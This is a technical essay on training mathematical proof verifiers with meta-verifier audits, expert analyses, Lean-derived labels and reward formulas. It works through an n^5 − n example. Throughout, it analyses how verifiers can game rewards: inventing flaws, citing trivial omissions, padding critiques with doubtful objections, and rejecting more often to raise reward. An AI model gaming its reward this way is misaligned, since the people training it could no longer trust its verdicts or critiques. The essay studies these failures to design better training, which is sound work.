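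Rahman and colleagues also tested a method called meta-critique, which sounds like an audit but rewrites the verification. The same model does everything, with a different prompt for each of three steps:

1. It writes an initial verification of the solution.
2. It criticises that verification, looking for missed mistakes, correct steps marked as wrong, and flawed reasoning.
3. It merges the criticism into the initial verification to produce a final one.

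The final verification then becomes a training example for a process reward model. A combined version first selects a verification by majority verdict and then applies steps 2 and 3 to it.

Unlike DeepSeek's audit, meta-critique looks for missed mistakes. Given a "no flaws" verification of the n⁵ − n proof, it could add the objection to n² + 1, while the audit would leave the verification unchanged and score it 1. But the model has to find a flaw it has just missed, and it may also add an invented flaw while rewriting. A rewritten verification is training text for another model to imitate, while an audit provides the score that reinforcement learning needs for each critique the verifier wrote.

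The last of these methods compares judgements with one another. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), by researchers at Meta, Berkeley and New York University, has Llama-3-8B-Instruct answer users' questions, judge the answers and, as a "meta-judge", judge its own judgements. For each question, the model writes seven answers and 11 judgements of each answer, with scores out of 5. The researchers take the answer whose scores vary the most, and the meta-judge compares the judgements of that answer in pairs. It sees each pair in both orders, because it might favour whichever judgement comes first.

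The researchers convert the wins and losses into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. Training then favours the highest-rated judgement over the lowest-rated one. The rubric covers general helpfulness, with points for relevance, completeness and a clear answer.

This meta-judge ranks judgements. If one critique invents an error in the factorisation of n⁵ − n and the other invents an error in the argument for 6, an audit gives both a 0, but the meta-judge ranks one above the other unless its choices in the two orders cancel out. One advantage over DeepSeek's scale is that the comparison can separate critiques that would all get 0.5.

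The meta-judge also tended to prefer longer judgements, so the researchers discarded pairs in which the winner exceeded a length limit. DeepSeek's audit gives no credit for extra flaws, but the model that follows its instructions could still prefer longer judgements.

### Hard cases

The instructions treat a cited flaw as either reasonable or unreasonable. Some objections are hard to place in either group.

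The first kind is a real but trivial gap. Step 2 of the n⁵ − n proof concludes that 6 divides the product because 2 and 3 do, without mentioning that 2 and 3 have no common factor. A critique can cite only this omission, miss the false claim about n² + 1, and give the proof 0.5, the score for a proof with "some details omitted". The audit score is 1 because the omission exists and literally fits the description of that score. The expert also gave 0.5, though for the false claim, so the score reward is 1 as well and the verifier gets full marks.

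Citing an omitted detail is the easiest way around the audit, because most proofs leave out some detail and the verifier does not need to invent anything. A stricter meta-verifier could decide that the omission does not justify taking off points. The verifier's score of 0.5 would then not match the flaw it cited, and the audit score would drop to 0.5. If the proof had no other flaw, an expert would probably give it 1, and the score reward would also drop to 0.5.

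*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) tries to keep trivial objections out at the start with a prompt that forbids the verifier to report issues affecting only optional commentary. This would exclude a complaint about a loosely worded remark after the proof, but probably not the complaint about 2 and 3, since step 2 is part of the argument.

A critique can also make a true complaint about the wrong step. Suppose it objects that 5 may not divide n⁵ − n, and cites step 4 of the proof, which concludes that 30 does. The proof has failed to establish divisibility by 5, but the mistake is in step 3. The inference in step 4 is correct, because a number divisible by both 5 and 6 is divisible by 30. DeepSeek's instructions have no rule about a flaw's location, so a lenient meta-verifier could accept the complaint, and a strict one could reject it because step 4 contains no error.

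Whether the complaint cites an acceptable step depends on the convention for marking steps. The evaluation prompt in *Reference-Free Evaluation of Reasoning in Open-Ended Question Answering* (2026) counts a step as incorrect if it builds on an earlier error, so step 4 is wrong and the complaint can cite it. Under a convention that asks for the first error, the complaint would have to cite step 3.

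Two other methods reduce the ambiguity. One is the prompt in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, which requires the verifier to quote the exact text that contains the error, unless the error concerns the whole solution. The verifier would have to quote a sentence from step 4, and a meta-verifier could see that nothing in the sentence is false.

*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) goes beyond location and uses GPT-5.5 to compare a verifier's objections with errors that expert referees found. GPT-5.5 first states the "concrete essence" of each known error in one sentence, such as the exact false statement or the missing condition, and then decides whether the verifier identified it. Here the essence is that 5 need not divide n² + 1. An objection to step 4 that mentions this claim would match, while one that only doubts the divisibility by 5 might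 not. The method requires the referees' list of errors, so it cannot be used for a reference-free audit.

The location of a cited flaw matters more for revising a proof than for scoring it. If the verifier objects to step 4 when the error is in step 3, the objection directs the proof generator to a sound inference, although a capable generator may trace the problem back to step 3.

Disputes over how much detail a proof needs are the hardest to settle, because the answer depends on the intended reader. Someone could replace step 3 with one sentence stating that, by Fermat's little theorem, n⁵ and n leave the same remainder when divided by 5. This is correct, and most university mathematicians would accept it, but a verifier could still object that the proof uses the theorem without proving it. DeepSeek's rule on published results supports the objection if read literally, but it does not specify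 whether it covers standard textbook theorems.

Models often raise objections of this kind. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) reports that language models struggle with conventions that mathematicians leave unstated and frequently treat harmless notation as a flaw. The verifier in *Theorist Toolbox* objected to proofs for lacking unnecessary generality and also had trouble with conventions. Its user treated every finding as something for a person to check, and did not measure how often that person was wrong. Both accounts are consistent with the over-strict rejections that Kong and colleagues found in GPT-5.5.

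The meta-verifier can remove such objections only if it applies the right standard for how much a proof may leave out. The scoring rules in its instructions require steps to be "clearly demonstrated" but do not specify for what reader. It has to learn the standard from the critiques that DeepSeek's experts graded, so its standard depends on what those experts considered a reasonable complaint.

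## Where the meta-verifier's training labels come from

Training a meta-verifier requires a way to tell good critiques from bad ones. DeepSeek paid experts to grade critiques directly. Experts can instead analyse the proofs, and a model can then compare each critique with their analysis. If a critique gives the location of the error, a simple rule can check it against the true location. A model can also criticise its own verification, which needs no new labels. These methods differ in cost and in which proofs they can be used on.

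### Expert grades of critiques

DeepSeek's procedure had four steps:

1. Shao and colleagues trained the initial verifier on expert scores of proofs.
2. Mathematical experts graded that verifier's critiques 0, 0.5 or 1, under the same rules that the meta-verifier now follows.
3. The researchers trained a separate model, the meta-verifier, to predict those grades.
4. They trained the verifier on both sets of expert data, with the meta-verifier's audit score as part of its reward for critiques.

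A training example for the meta-verifier consists of a problem, a proof, a critique and an expert's grade of the critique. Training uses the same format and score rewards as for the first verifier, but this grade replaces the expert's score for the proof.

The last step produces a model that can both critique proofs and audit critiques. When it gets a proof, it writes a critique, which the dedicated meta-verifier audits. When it gets a critique that an expert has graded, it writes an audit and gets a higher reward the closer its grade is to the expert's. Shao and colleagues later used this model both to score the proof generator's proofs and to audit the generator's assessments of its own work.

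The expert's grade is a single number, so training the meta-verifier on it has the same weakness as training the first verifier: a correct score earns full reward even if the reason for it is false. Suppose the meta-verifier gives a 0 to the critique that attacks the factorisation of n⁵ − n, on the false ground that the proof contains no factorisation. The expert also gave that critique a 0, so the meta-verifier earns full reward.

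A meta-verifier can also get a high reward by giving every critique a 1 without checking it. Its reward is then 1 − |1 − g| = g whenever the expert's grade is g, so its average reward equals the average expert grade. The trained meta-verifier gave the first verifier's critiques an average score of 0.85 on held-out proofs. If the experts' grades had a similar average, always answering 1 would get an average reward of 0.85 out of 1. The experts may have graded a mix with more bad critiques, which would lower this reward, but Shao and colleagues do not describe the mix.

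They also do not report how many critiques the experts graded, how often two experts agreed, or how often the trained meta-verifier matched an expert on critiques outside its training data. The last figure matters most, because the verifier learns from the meta-verifier's grades and would learn its errors too.

Grading a critique probably takes less work than analysing a proof, since the expert only has to check the flaws that the critique cites. But each grade applies to only one critique, so if the verifier writes another critique of the same proof, it has to be graded again, either by an expert or by a model trained on many such grades.

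### Expert analyses of proofs

An analysis of the proof itself can be used to score any number of critiques of that proof. In the training run that Kong and colleagues describe, the verifier writes 16 critiques each time a proof comes up, and one expert analysis is enough to score them all.

Their annotators have doctoral-level training in mathematics. Each sees the problem, an official solution if there is one, the model-written proof and several models' assessments of it. They are told not to trust these assessments, but the assessments could still influence the result, since an annotator who has just read an objection to step 3 will probably look harder at that step than at the others.

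The annotator then fills in a short record:

- a comment on the whole proof, explaining which parts hold and which fail;
- the number of the step with the first fatal error, or −1 if there is none;
- the numbers of any steps before it with recoverable errors, or −1 if there are none;
- a flag for proofs that cannot be judged, for example because the text is corrupted.

A fatal error invalidates the whole argument or keeps it from reaching its conclusion. Examples are proving only one direction of an equivalence, or treating a necessary condition as sufficient. A recoverable error, such as a slip in notation or a short missing justification, needs only a small correction and leaves the strategy unchanged. Annotators flag doubtful cases for discussion, and the false claim about n² + 1 could be one.

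Kong and colleagues collected about 2,000 of these analyses for training. They had chosen proofs on which repeated checks disagreed, and most of those proofs were flawed. A verifier trained on them alone would learn to reject too readily, so the researchers added about 1,200 valid proofs. To make these, they had the models that wrote the flawed proofs repair them using the experts' suggested corrections, and kept the repairs that strong models such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.5 accepted.

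A valid proof needs no detailed analysis, because the record only has to show that there are no errors. But the checking models may pass a repaired proof that is still wrong, and a verifier would then get no reward for finding the remaining error.

The researchers used gpt-oss-120b as the meta-verifier without training it further. They instructed it to treat the expert's record as the truth and not to grade the proof afresh. A cited flaw counts as a match only if the expert marked the same step for materially the same reason and the text of the proof supports the complaint. The complaint about step 4 of the n⁵ − n proof would therefore fail if the expert had marked only step 3. The prompt's rule is also that a proof is correct only if the record has no errors of either kind, although under the annotation protocol recoverable errors don't necessarily invalidate a proof.

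The comparison is easy enough that gpt-oss-120b agreed with expert assessments 96.7% of the time, although it is a poor verifier by itself. On VerifierBench it rejected only 38.7% of the invalid proofs, and only 32.0% when a rejection had to give correct reasons to count. A cheap model can do the audit because the expert's analysis makes up for this weakness.

This also means the audit inherits the expert's mistakes. If a verifier finds a real flaw that the expert overlooked, the meta-verifier has to treat it as invented. Kong and colleagues make one exception, for flaws that come after the first fatal error, since their experts did not have to record those. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* also assumes that the referees missed nothing, because its prompt presents their list of errors as "correct and complete". Referees of long proofs do miss errors, so a strong verifier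 could lose credit for finding them.

### Error locations that a rule can check

For some kinds of output, a program can compare the critique with the expert's record, without a model. *OmniVerifier-M1* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains verifiers to decide whether an image matches the prompt that produced it. When the image is wrong, the verifier draws a box around the faulty region. A program compares this box with the true one by intersection over union, the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If two boxes of 100 square units share 50, the result is 50/150, or about 0.33.

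The researchers compared this rule with an audit of written explanations, in which the small model Qwen3-4B judged whether the verifier's explanation meant the same as a reference explanation. They trained two verifiers in both ways for 80 steps and tested them on ViVerBench, a benchmark for checking images:

| Starting model | Before training | Trained with boxes | Trained with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
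| OmniVerifier-7B | 0.650 | 0.661 | 0.662 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.654 | 0.671 | 0.670 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that boxes beat explanations, but the scores are practically equal. The rule was much faster, taking 0.021 milliseconds per sample compared with 20.2 for the judge model, and it made each training step about a fifth shorter. They also argue that a rule keeps the verifier from exploiting a judge model's weaknesses. That is plausible, but the run with the judge model reached about the same scores, so the experiment gives no sign that exploitation did any harm.

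The method removes the judge model but doesn't reduce the annotation work, because the rule still needs labels. Every faulty image in the training data came with a true box and a reference explanation.

In a proof, the nearest equivalent of a box is a step number. Kong and colleagues already ask their verifier for the number of the first wrong step, but their audit discards it and takes the location from the critique's text. A program could instead compare the number with the expert's. Partial credit would be harder to give than it is for images, where a box that nearly covers the faulty region is nearly right. In the n⁵ − n proof, steps 2 and 4 are both next to the faulty step 3, but step 4 depends on step 3, while step 2 is unrelated to it.

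Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *LeanPRM*, obtained step labels for proofs without human annotation. They had a model prove theorems that already had a formal statement, writing each step in both ordinary language and Lean. The model got no feedback from Lean, so its mistakes stayed in the proof. Lean then checked the formal steps in order. Steps before the first failure were labeled correct, and the failing step and all later ones were labeled incorrect. The verifier trained only on the ordinary-language text and the labels.

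Lean can also reject a mathematically sound step, for example because of a syntax error. A second model therefore reads each failure, tries once to repair the syntax, and classifies any failures that remain. It also compares the ordinary-language steps with the formal ones. This would matter for the n⁵ − n proof, where the formal version of step 3 might prove directly that 5 divides n⁵ − n. Lean would accept that version even though the ordinary-language step makes the false claim about n² + 1.

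The reward depends mainly on the step labels:

r = 0.7 × R_step + 0.3 × (1 if the verdict on the whole proof is right, otherwise 0)

For a flawed proof, R_step is the share of correct steps that the verifier labels correct multiplied by the share of incorrect steps that it labels incorrect. In the n⁵ − n proof, steps 1 and 2 are correct, and steps 3 and 4 count as incorrect. A verifier that labels them this way gets a reward of 1. If a verifier cites a nonexistent error in the factorisation and labels every step incorrect, it gets steps 1 and 2 wrong, so R_step is 0 and its reward is 0.3, for the verdict. DeepSeek's score reward gave both critiques full marks.

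Error locations are also harder to guess than scores. The corpus has 152,005 labelled steps in 10,634 proofs, or about 14 steps per proof. If errors were spread evenly, randomly guessing which step was the first bad one in a proof known to be wrong would succeed about once in 14 attempts.

But a verifier can cite the right step for the wrong reason. It could object to step 3 with n = 3 as its counterexample, even though the claim about n² + 1 holds there, and still earn the full reward. An audit of the text could catch this.

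The labels also contain errors. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 check samples without seeing the labels. It disputed one of 52 proofs labelled correct, but found no error in 20 of the 47 labelled incorrect. Most of the disagreement came from failures of the formalisation, so the researchers removed every proof whose first failure was of that kind. In each of the two largest remaining classes of failure, unjustified assumptions and invalid inequality bounds, Opus 5 judged 13 of 30 flagged steps sound. Opus 5 may have missed some errors, but the researchers attribute most of these verdicts to correct steps that failed in Lean for formal reasons. Training on such labels rewards a verifier for inventing flaws in sound steps.

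The labels were still useful. After equal amounts of training, a 4-billion-parameter verifier trained on them reached 72.8% balanced accuracy on Pandit and colleagues' Hard2Verify, compared with 63.1% for one trained on PRM800K, a large set of human step labels for short-answer problems. On ProcessBench, which also uses problems with final answers, the verifier trained on human labels did better, scoring 83.0 against 74.9. The match between training and test problems may explain part of the difference, since LeanPRM consists of proofs.

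The method works only with a formal statement of the theorem and a model that can write the formal steps next to the ordinary ones. It can't label a proof that another generator wrote only in ordinary language, because Lean would have no formal steps to check.

### A model's criticism of its own verification

In Rahman and colleagues' meta-critique, a model criticises and rewrites its own verification. This requires no experts or Lean, only three model calls for each training example.

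To test the method, Rahman and colleagues had Qwen3-32B verify solutions to 8,000 problems with final answers and trained a 14-billion-parameter model on about 63,000 of the results. They measured how well the trained model found the earliest wrong step in ProcessBench solutions. Every method that used more computation, including meta-critique, beat training on single verifications by at least 1.9 points of F1, a measure that balances accuracy on correct and incorrect solutions.

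Having the model criticise its own verification (meta-critique) added little once it had already voted. Training on a verification picked by majority verdict gave an F1 of 66.6, and applying meta-critique to that verification gave 66.9. For a version of the trained model that also explains its judgements, meta-critique lowered the F1 from 65.0 to 63.7. Voting separately on each step gave the best result for both versions. The researchers also labelled 788 steps without seeing the model's labels. The step votes agreed with the researchers' labels 89% of the time, compared with 76% for single verifications.

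Rahman and colleagues also gave the verifier the correct final answer, and this produced worse training data than voting on each step. They explain that the answer misled the verifier, which passed flawed steps when the solution's final answer was right and rejected sound steps when it was wrong. This shows that a reference can hurt when it describes the problem instead of the solution being checked. The result does not count against expert analyses, because a final answer doesn't identify which step failed.

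None of these experiments used proofs, where a missing justification is harder to notice than a wrong step in a short calculation.

### Audits with and without an expert's analysis

DeepSeek trained its meta-verifier on grades from experts, and its audit is reference-free. Kong and colleagues' audit is reference-based, and during each audit their meta-verifier reads an analysis supplied by experts.

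The two can score the same critique very differently. The table below assumes that the expert recorded the claim about n² + 1 as the only error in the n⁵ − n proof and called it recoverable. The verifier gives the proof 0.5 in every row except the last, where it gives 1:

| Flaws the verifier cites | Reference-free, DeepSeek's rules | Reference-based, Kong and colleagues' rules |
|---|---|---|
| The claim about n² + 1, with n = 4 as a counterexample | 1 | 1 |
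| An error in the factorisation | 0 | 0.5 |
| Both of these | 0.5 | 0.5 or 0.75 |
| Only the unstated fact that 2 and 3 have no common factor | 1 | 0.5 |
| None | 1 | 0 |

The reference-based audit catches the missed flaw and the trivial objection, both of which pass the reference-free audit. It penalizes the invented error less, because its scale also gives credit for rejecting a flawed proof. DeepSeek rewards the verdict separately, through the score reward.

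Wang and colleagues compared the two approaches directly, on 49 critiques that their judges had written about pairs of responses from HelpSteer3. In the reference-free version, a model decided whether the critique was correct. In the reference-based version, it extracted the main points from the critique and from a human reviewer's critique, leaving out nitpicks, and measured the overlap. The figures are the percentage of critiques that each version classified correctly:

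| Auditing model | Without the human critique | With the human critique |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.5 | 91.8 |
| GPT-5 mini | 49.0 | 85.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 26.5 | 73.5 |

With a human critique to compare against, GPT-4o mini did as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro without one, at a twenty-fifth of the price per token. Without a human critique, GPT-4o mini did worse than chance. The sample is tiny, and Gemini's two scores differ by only nine critiques. The difference may also be smaller for proofs, because a model can check an alleged error in a factorisation by multiplying out the factors, whereas a judge comparing two essays can't know what a particular reviewer cared about. Shao and colleagues' missing accuracy figure would have been the natural test of this.

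Reference-based audits are therefore more reliable, but they only work on proofs that an expert has analysed. An official solution to the problem can't replace that analysis, because the proof may take a different route and make errors that have no counterpart in the solution. Each new proof needs its own analysis, and proof generators can write a great many. DeepSeek's search for hard competition problems can produce 64 + 16 × 512 = 8,256 proofs of a single problem, about four times as many as Kong and colleagues' experts analysed for their whole training set. Only a reference-free audit can check critiques of proofs that no expert has analysed.

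A reference-based audit can still help with them indirectly, by training a verifier that works without references. Kong and colleagues do this, but nothing audits their verifier's critiques when it checks new proofs.

Wang and colleagues combined the two by scoring a judge's critiques against human ones, then training a second model, MetaRM, to predict those scores without seeing the human critiques. MetaRM could then score critiques on data where no human had written any. The same could work for proofs. Researchers could score any number of critiques against Kong and colleagues' 2,000 analyses and use the scores to train a reference-free meta-verifier, without experts grading each critique. It would have trouble predicting scores that depend on flaws the critique missed, since it would have to find those flaws itself.

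Wang and colleagues also keep updating MetaRM while the judge trains, because the judge's critiques change and a fixed MetaRM becomes less accurate on them. DeepSeek's meta-verifier has the same problem, since experts graded the critiques of an early verifier, which then kept changing. Shao and colleagues do not report whether experts graded any critiques from later versions.

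## How the audit changes the verifier's reward

Once Shao and colleagues had trained a meta-verifier, they multiplied the verifier's reward by its audit score:

R_V = R_format × R_score × R_meta

The format reward, R_format, is still 1 or 0, and the score reward, R_score, is still 1 minus the distance between the verifier's score and the expert's. R_meta is the audit score of 0, 0.5 or 1. If any factor is zero, the whole reward is zero.

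The table applies the formula to the five critiques of the n⁵ − n proof, assuming each has the right format and the expert gave the proof 0.5. Before DeepSeek added the audit, the score reward was the whole reward for a critique in the right format.

| Flaws the verifier cites | Score it gives | Score reward | Audit score | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The claim about n² + 1, with n = 4 as a counterexample | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
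| An error in the factorisation | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Both of these | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| None | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| The claim about n² + 1, described as fatal | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

With the audit, the critique that invents an error earns nothing instead of the full reward. The critique that cites no flaws keeps its 0.5, because the meta-verifier does not penalize missed flaws. The critique that found the false claim but called it fatal drops to 0.25, half the reward for citing no flaws. Its harsh score lowers its reward twice, once for differing from the expert's score and once for not fitting the flaw.

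The audit also changes which critiques GRPO reinforces. In the earlier group of eight critiques, two cited the false claim, three cited the invented error and three found no error. The average reward was 0.8125, and training reinforced all five critiques that scored the proof 0.5. With the audit, the average is (2 × 1 + 3 × 0 + 3 × 0.5) / 8 = 0.4375. The two critiques that cited the false claim are now 0.5625 above the average, and the three that cited the invented error are 0.4375 below it. But the three that found no error are 0.0625 above it, so training now slightly reinforces them. With these three types of critique, finding no error earns more than the group average whenever critiques citing invented flaws outnumber those citing real ones.

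The audit also makes lucky guesses worth much less. Without it, a verifier that settles half the proofs correctly and answers 0 on the rest averages 0.8625 on the earlier illustrative mix of expert scores. If it invents an error to justify each guess, the audit cuts the reward for those guesses to 0 and the average to 0.50. If it accepts the proofs it can't settle, it averages 0.64. If it answers 0 and cites no flaw, it averages 0.68, because its score doesn't match its findings and the audit score is 0.5 each time. Guessing without an explanation therefore earns more than inventing one, but much less than finding the real flaw.

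### Three incentives in the published rules

Some arithmetic on the published rules gives three incentives, but Shao and colleagues do not report whether their verifier behaves this way. The calculations assume that the meta-verifier classifies every cited flaw correctly, that the critique's wording is accurate, and that any real flaw the critique cites fits the score it gives.

**With the audit, the verifier does better to leave out a flaw that is probably not real.** Suppose an expert gave a proof 0.5 and the verifier suspects one flaw, which is real with probability p. If the verifier cites the flaw and gives 0.5, it earns 1 when the flaw is real and 0 when it isn't, so its expected reward is p. If it cites nothing and gives 1, it earns 0.5, so citing the flaw is better only if p is above 50%. Without the audit, citing the flaw and giving 0.5 would earn 1 whatever the value of p.

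In practice the verifier doesn't know the expert's score, and the threshold can be higher. Suppose the suspected flaw is the only thing that could be wrong, so the expert gave 0.5 if it is real and 1 if it isn't. These are the expected rewards:

- citing the flaw and giving 0.5: p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p
- citing nothing and giving 1: p × 0.5 + (1 − p) × 1 = 1 − p/2

Citing the flaw and not citing it earn the same average reward at p = 2/3. With the score reward alone, citing it would earn p + (1 − p)/2 on average, and the two options would be equal at p = 1/2. The audit therefore makes the verifier more cautious about citing small flaws. It doesn't have this effect for a flaw that would be fatal if real, because giving a valid proof 0 already loses the whole score reward.

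A verifier that cites only flaws it is confident about helps a proof generator that would otherwise revise correct steps, but it also lets real flaws through. Running the verifier several times helps if it cites the flaw in some attempts, but not if it thinks the flaw is 40% likely to be real and leaves it out every time. DeepSeek's verifier scored proofs as accurately after the audit as before, which suggests that such omissions did not happen on a large scale, because a verifier that switched from 0.5 to 1 on many proofs worth 0.5 would have become less accurate.

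A trainer could also penalize the verifier for accepting flawed proofs. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026), which trains a model to judge computer programs, compares two runs that differ only in whether accepting a faulty program subtracts 0.5 from the reward. On hard problems, the penalty raised the share of accepted programs that were correct from 77.78% to 80.98%. But the share of correct programs that the model accepted fell from 76.67% to 62.86%, so the penalty mostly made the model stricter.

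**Cite few flaws when they are probably real.** Suppose the verifier cites n flaws, each real with probability p independently of the others. All of them are real with probability pⁿ, which gives an audit score of 1. All of them are invented with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which gives 0. Any mixture gives 0.5. The expected audit score is therefore:

pⁿ + 0.5 × (1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ) = 1/2 + (pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ)/2

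If the verifier also gives the expert's score, this is its expected reward:

| Chance that each flaw is real | 1 flaw | 2 flaws | 5 flaws | 10 flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.49 |

If each flaw a verifier cites has a 90% chance of being real, it earns 0.90 on average for citing one flaw and 0.80 for citing five. Citing another real flaw doesn't raise the reward, but citing a false one can lower a perfect audit score to 0.5. The verifier therefore does best by citing only the flaw it is most sure of. With two flaws, the expected audit score is the average of their probabilities of being real, so a verifier that is certain of one flaw and 80% sure of another earns 1 for citing only the first and 0.9 on average for citing both.

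This incentive to leave out flaws is a problem if a proof generator will use the critique to revise its proof, because the critique then needs to include every flaw. The score reward offsets the incentive only when leaving out a flaw changes the score, which doesn't happen when all the flaws are minor.

**Citing more flaws helps when they are probably invented.** The last row of the table shows the opposite pattern. A verifier whose objections are real 30% of the time has an expected audit score of 0.30 if it cites one and 0.42 if it cites five, because one real flaw among the five is enough for a score of 0.5. Adding a flaw that is certain to exist helps even more. If the verifier cites one such objection along with the trivial omission about 2 and 3, its expected score rises from 0.30 to 0.65.

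Padding with doubtful flaws never raises the expected audit score above 0.5, so on a proof worth 0.5 the verifier still does better by citing nothing. On a proof worth 0, citing five doubtful errors earns more than citing one or accepting the proof, which earns nothing. Only a score of 0 with no explanation, which earns 0.5, would do better. GRPO compares the responses the verifier wrote, so if none of them gave an unexplained 0, the padded ones could have the highest average reward.

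Both of the last two incentives depend on the assumption that flaws are independent. If the flaws in a critique all depend on the same reading of the proof, so that they are all real or all invented, the expected audit score is p for any number of flaws and neither incentive exists. Flaws in actual critiques are presumably partly correlated. If the meta-verifier makes mistakes, p becomes the probability that it accepts a flaw, which the verifier can raise by making invented flaws sound plausible.

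### The objection to multiplying

Zhang and colleagues, who trained OmniVerifier-M1 to check images against their prompts, argue that multiplying the reward for a verdict by the reward for its explanation is a poor way to teach explanations. In what they call joint training, the verifier decides whether an image matches its prompt and, if it decides the image is wrong, draws a box around the faulty region. For a faulty image, joint training multiplies the verdict reward (1 or 0) by the box reward, which is 1 if the overlap with the true box reaches 0.6 and 0 otherwise. For a correct image, there is no box reward. Joint training adds a separate format reward in both cases.

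If the verdict is wrong, the product is 0 whatever the explanation, so good and bad explanations get the same reward and the verifier learns nothing from the audit. Zhang and colleagues show that the average learning signal for explanations is therefore at most the verifier's accuracy multiplied by what the signal would be if every explanation counted. A verifier that is right 60% of the time gets at most about 60% of that signal.

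The signal also becomes noisier relative to its size. Zhang and colleagues measure this with the signal-to-noise ratio, the squared average of the signal divided by its variance. If S is the ratio when every explanation counts and a is the verifier's accuracy, their derivation gives this ratio for joint training:

a × S / (1 + (1 − a) × S)

With S = 1, the ratio is 0.43 for a verifier that is right 60% of the time and 0.82 for one that is right 90% of the time. Multiplication can also shrink the variance. In this example, at 60% accuracy, the variance falls from 1 to 0.84, but the squared average falls much more, from 1 to 0.36.

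How much this matters for proofs depends on the verifier's accuracy, especially on flawed items, since only those need an explanation. Zhang and colleagues warn that explanations can hardly improve when accuracy is far below 1 early in training. Half of their images are correct, so random guessing gives an overall accuracy of about 50%, but accuracy on flawed items can be much lower for a verifier that accepts nearly everything. Before its training, Intern-S2-Preview-35B rejected only 38.7% of the invalid proofs in VerifierBench. A reward that required the right verdict would teach it nothing about explanations from the other 61%.

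DeepSeek's score reward gives partial credit, unlike a right-or-wrong verdict. If the verifier misses the expert's score by one level, such as giving 0.5 instead of 0, the audit still has half its effect on the reward. The audit has no effect only when the verifier gives 1 to a proof worth 0, or 0 to a proof worth 1.

In another respect, the problem is worse than the bound suggests. Zhang and colleagues' derivation uses the reward itself, but GRPO compares each reward with the rest of the group. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues, for example, rescale the rewards of eight responses within their group and apply the result to every token, or word fragment, of a response. A response with a below-average reward therefore becomes less likely as a whole, including any correct explanation in it. The critique that found the false claim about n² + 1 but called it fatal earns 0.25, so in a group like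 the one above, with an average of about 0.44, training would discourage the verifier from writing it, although it identifies the right line of the proof.

### Training verdicts and explanations separately

Zhang and colleagues instead separate the verdict and the explanation into two tasks. They train the verdict on the full set of images, with no reward for boxes. They then copy all the faulty images and use the copies to train only the boxes. A wrong verdict on an image no longer cancels the reward for locating its error, because the verdict and the boxes come from different responses.

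They trained the same two models as before with both methods and ran two tests besides ViVerBench. RefCOCO tests whether a model can find the object that a phrase describes. A further set of 400 faulty images, half synthetic and half real, tests whether the verifier's box overlaps the true one by at least 0.6:

| Model and training | ViVerBench | RefCOCO | Errors located, synthetic images | Errors located, real images |
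|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniVerifier-7B, before training | 0.650 | 0.773 | 0.290 | 0.265 |
| Joint | 0.661 | 0.780 | 0.545 | 0.495 |
| Separate | 0.668 | 0.791 | 0.710 | 0.670 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, before training | 0.654 | 0.831 | 0.375 | 0.325 |
| Joint | 0.671 | 0.847 | 0.665 | 0.605 |
| Separate | 0.680 | 0.866 | 0.780 | 0.725 |

Separate training beats joint training on verdicts by less than one percentage point (0.668 versus 0.661, and 0.680 versus 0.671). A different random seed might change gains this small, and the published tables give no spread across runs. The gains are also uneven. OmniVerifier-7B improved from 0.640 to 0.710 on counting tasks but fell from 0.497 to 0.441 on mazes, and Qwen3-VL-8B also fell on mazes, from 0.458 to 0.380.

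The gains in locating errors are much larger, between 11.5 and 17.5 points. That fits the argument, which is about the signal for explanations. But joint training also nearly doubled the share of errors OmniVerifier-7B located, so multiplying the rewards weakened the signal without blocking it. The test also somewhat favours separate training, because all its images are faulty, as are the copies used to train the boxes.

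Copying the faulty images makes each training batch 1.5 times as large, which could itself explain the improvement. To check this, Zhang and colleagues ran separate and joint training at both batch sizes. Separate training scored 0.6 to 0.9 points higher on ViVerBench in every comparison, and the larger batch made almost no difference to joint training.

Both models are small, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues concede that larger models tend to judge more accurately from the start, which would reduce the disadvantage of joint training, though they expect most of it to remain. A later paper from an overlapping team, *OmniVerifier-C1* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), also keeps tasks separate. Its verifier answers yes-or-no questions about parts of an image in some training samples and scores the whole image in others, using the same distance formula as DeepSeek's score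 reward. The paper's ViVerBench experiment compares graded verdicts with yes-or-no verdicts, so it does not test the separation again.

### What the product protects

Separate training rewards the verifier for a correct verdict without checking the reasons in that response. On a proof, it could cite a nonexistent error in the factorisation of n⁵ − n, give 0.5 and get the full reward, just as DeepSeek's first verifier could. It might still locate the false claim about n² + 1 in the other task. The method relies on that skill carrying over to the reasons the verifier writes when it gives a score, and a test of boxes on faulty images does not measure whether it does.

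The verdict task also keeps the weaknesses of a reward for verdicts alone. In *Beyond the Verdict*, a model trained on such a reward saw its reward keep rising during training, while its accuracy on separate problems stayed between 56% and 58%. The paper attributes this to the fact that 85% of the training programs were faulty, so the model could increase its reward just by rejecting more often. Zhang and colleagues used equal numbers of correct and faulty images, which removes that shortcut, but a model could still be right for the wrong reasons.

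Separation would cause a more serious problem with DeepSeek's audit. If the audit score were the only reward in the explanation task, the verifier could get the maximum reward on every proof by citing no flaws and giving a score of 1. Zhang and colleagues avoid this because they have a true box for each faulty image and give a reward of 0 when the box is missing. A reference-based audit could also prevent this for proofs, but only for those an expert has analysed.

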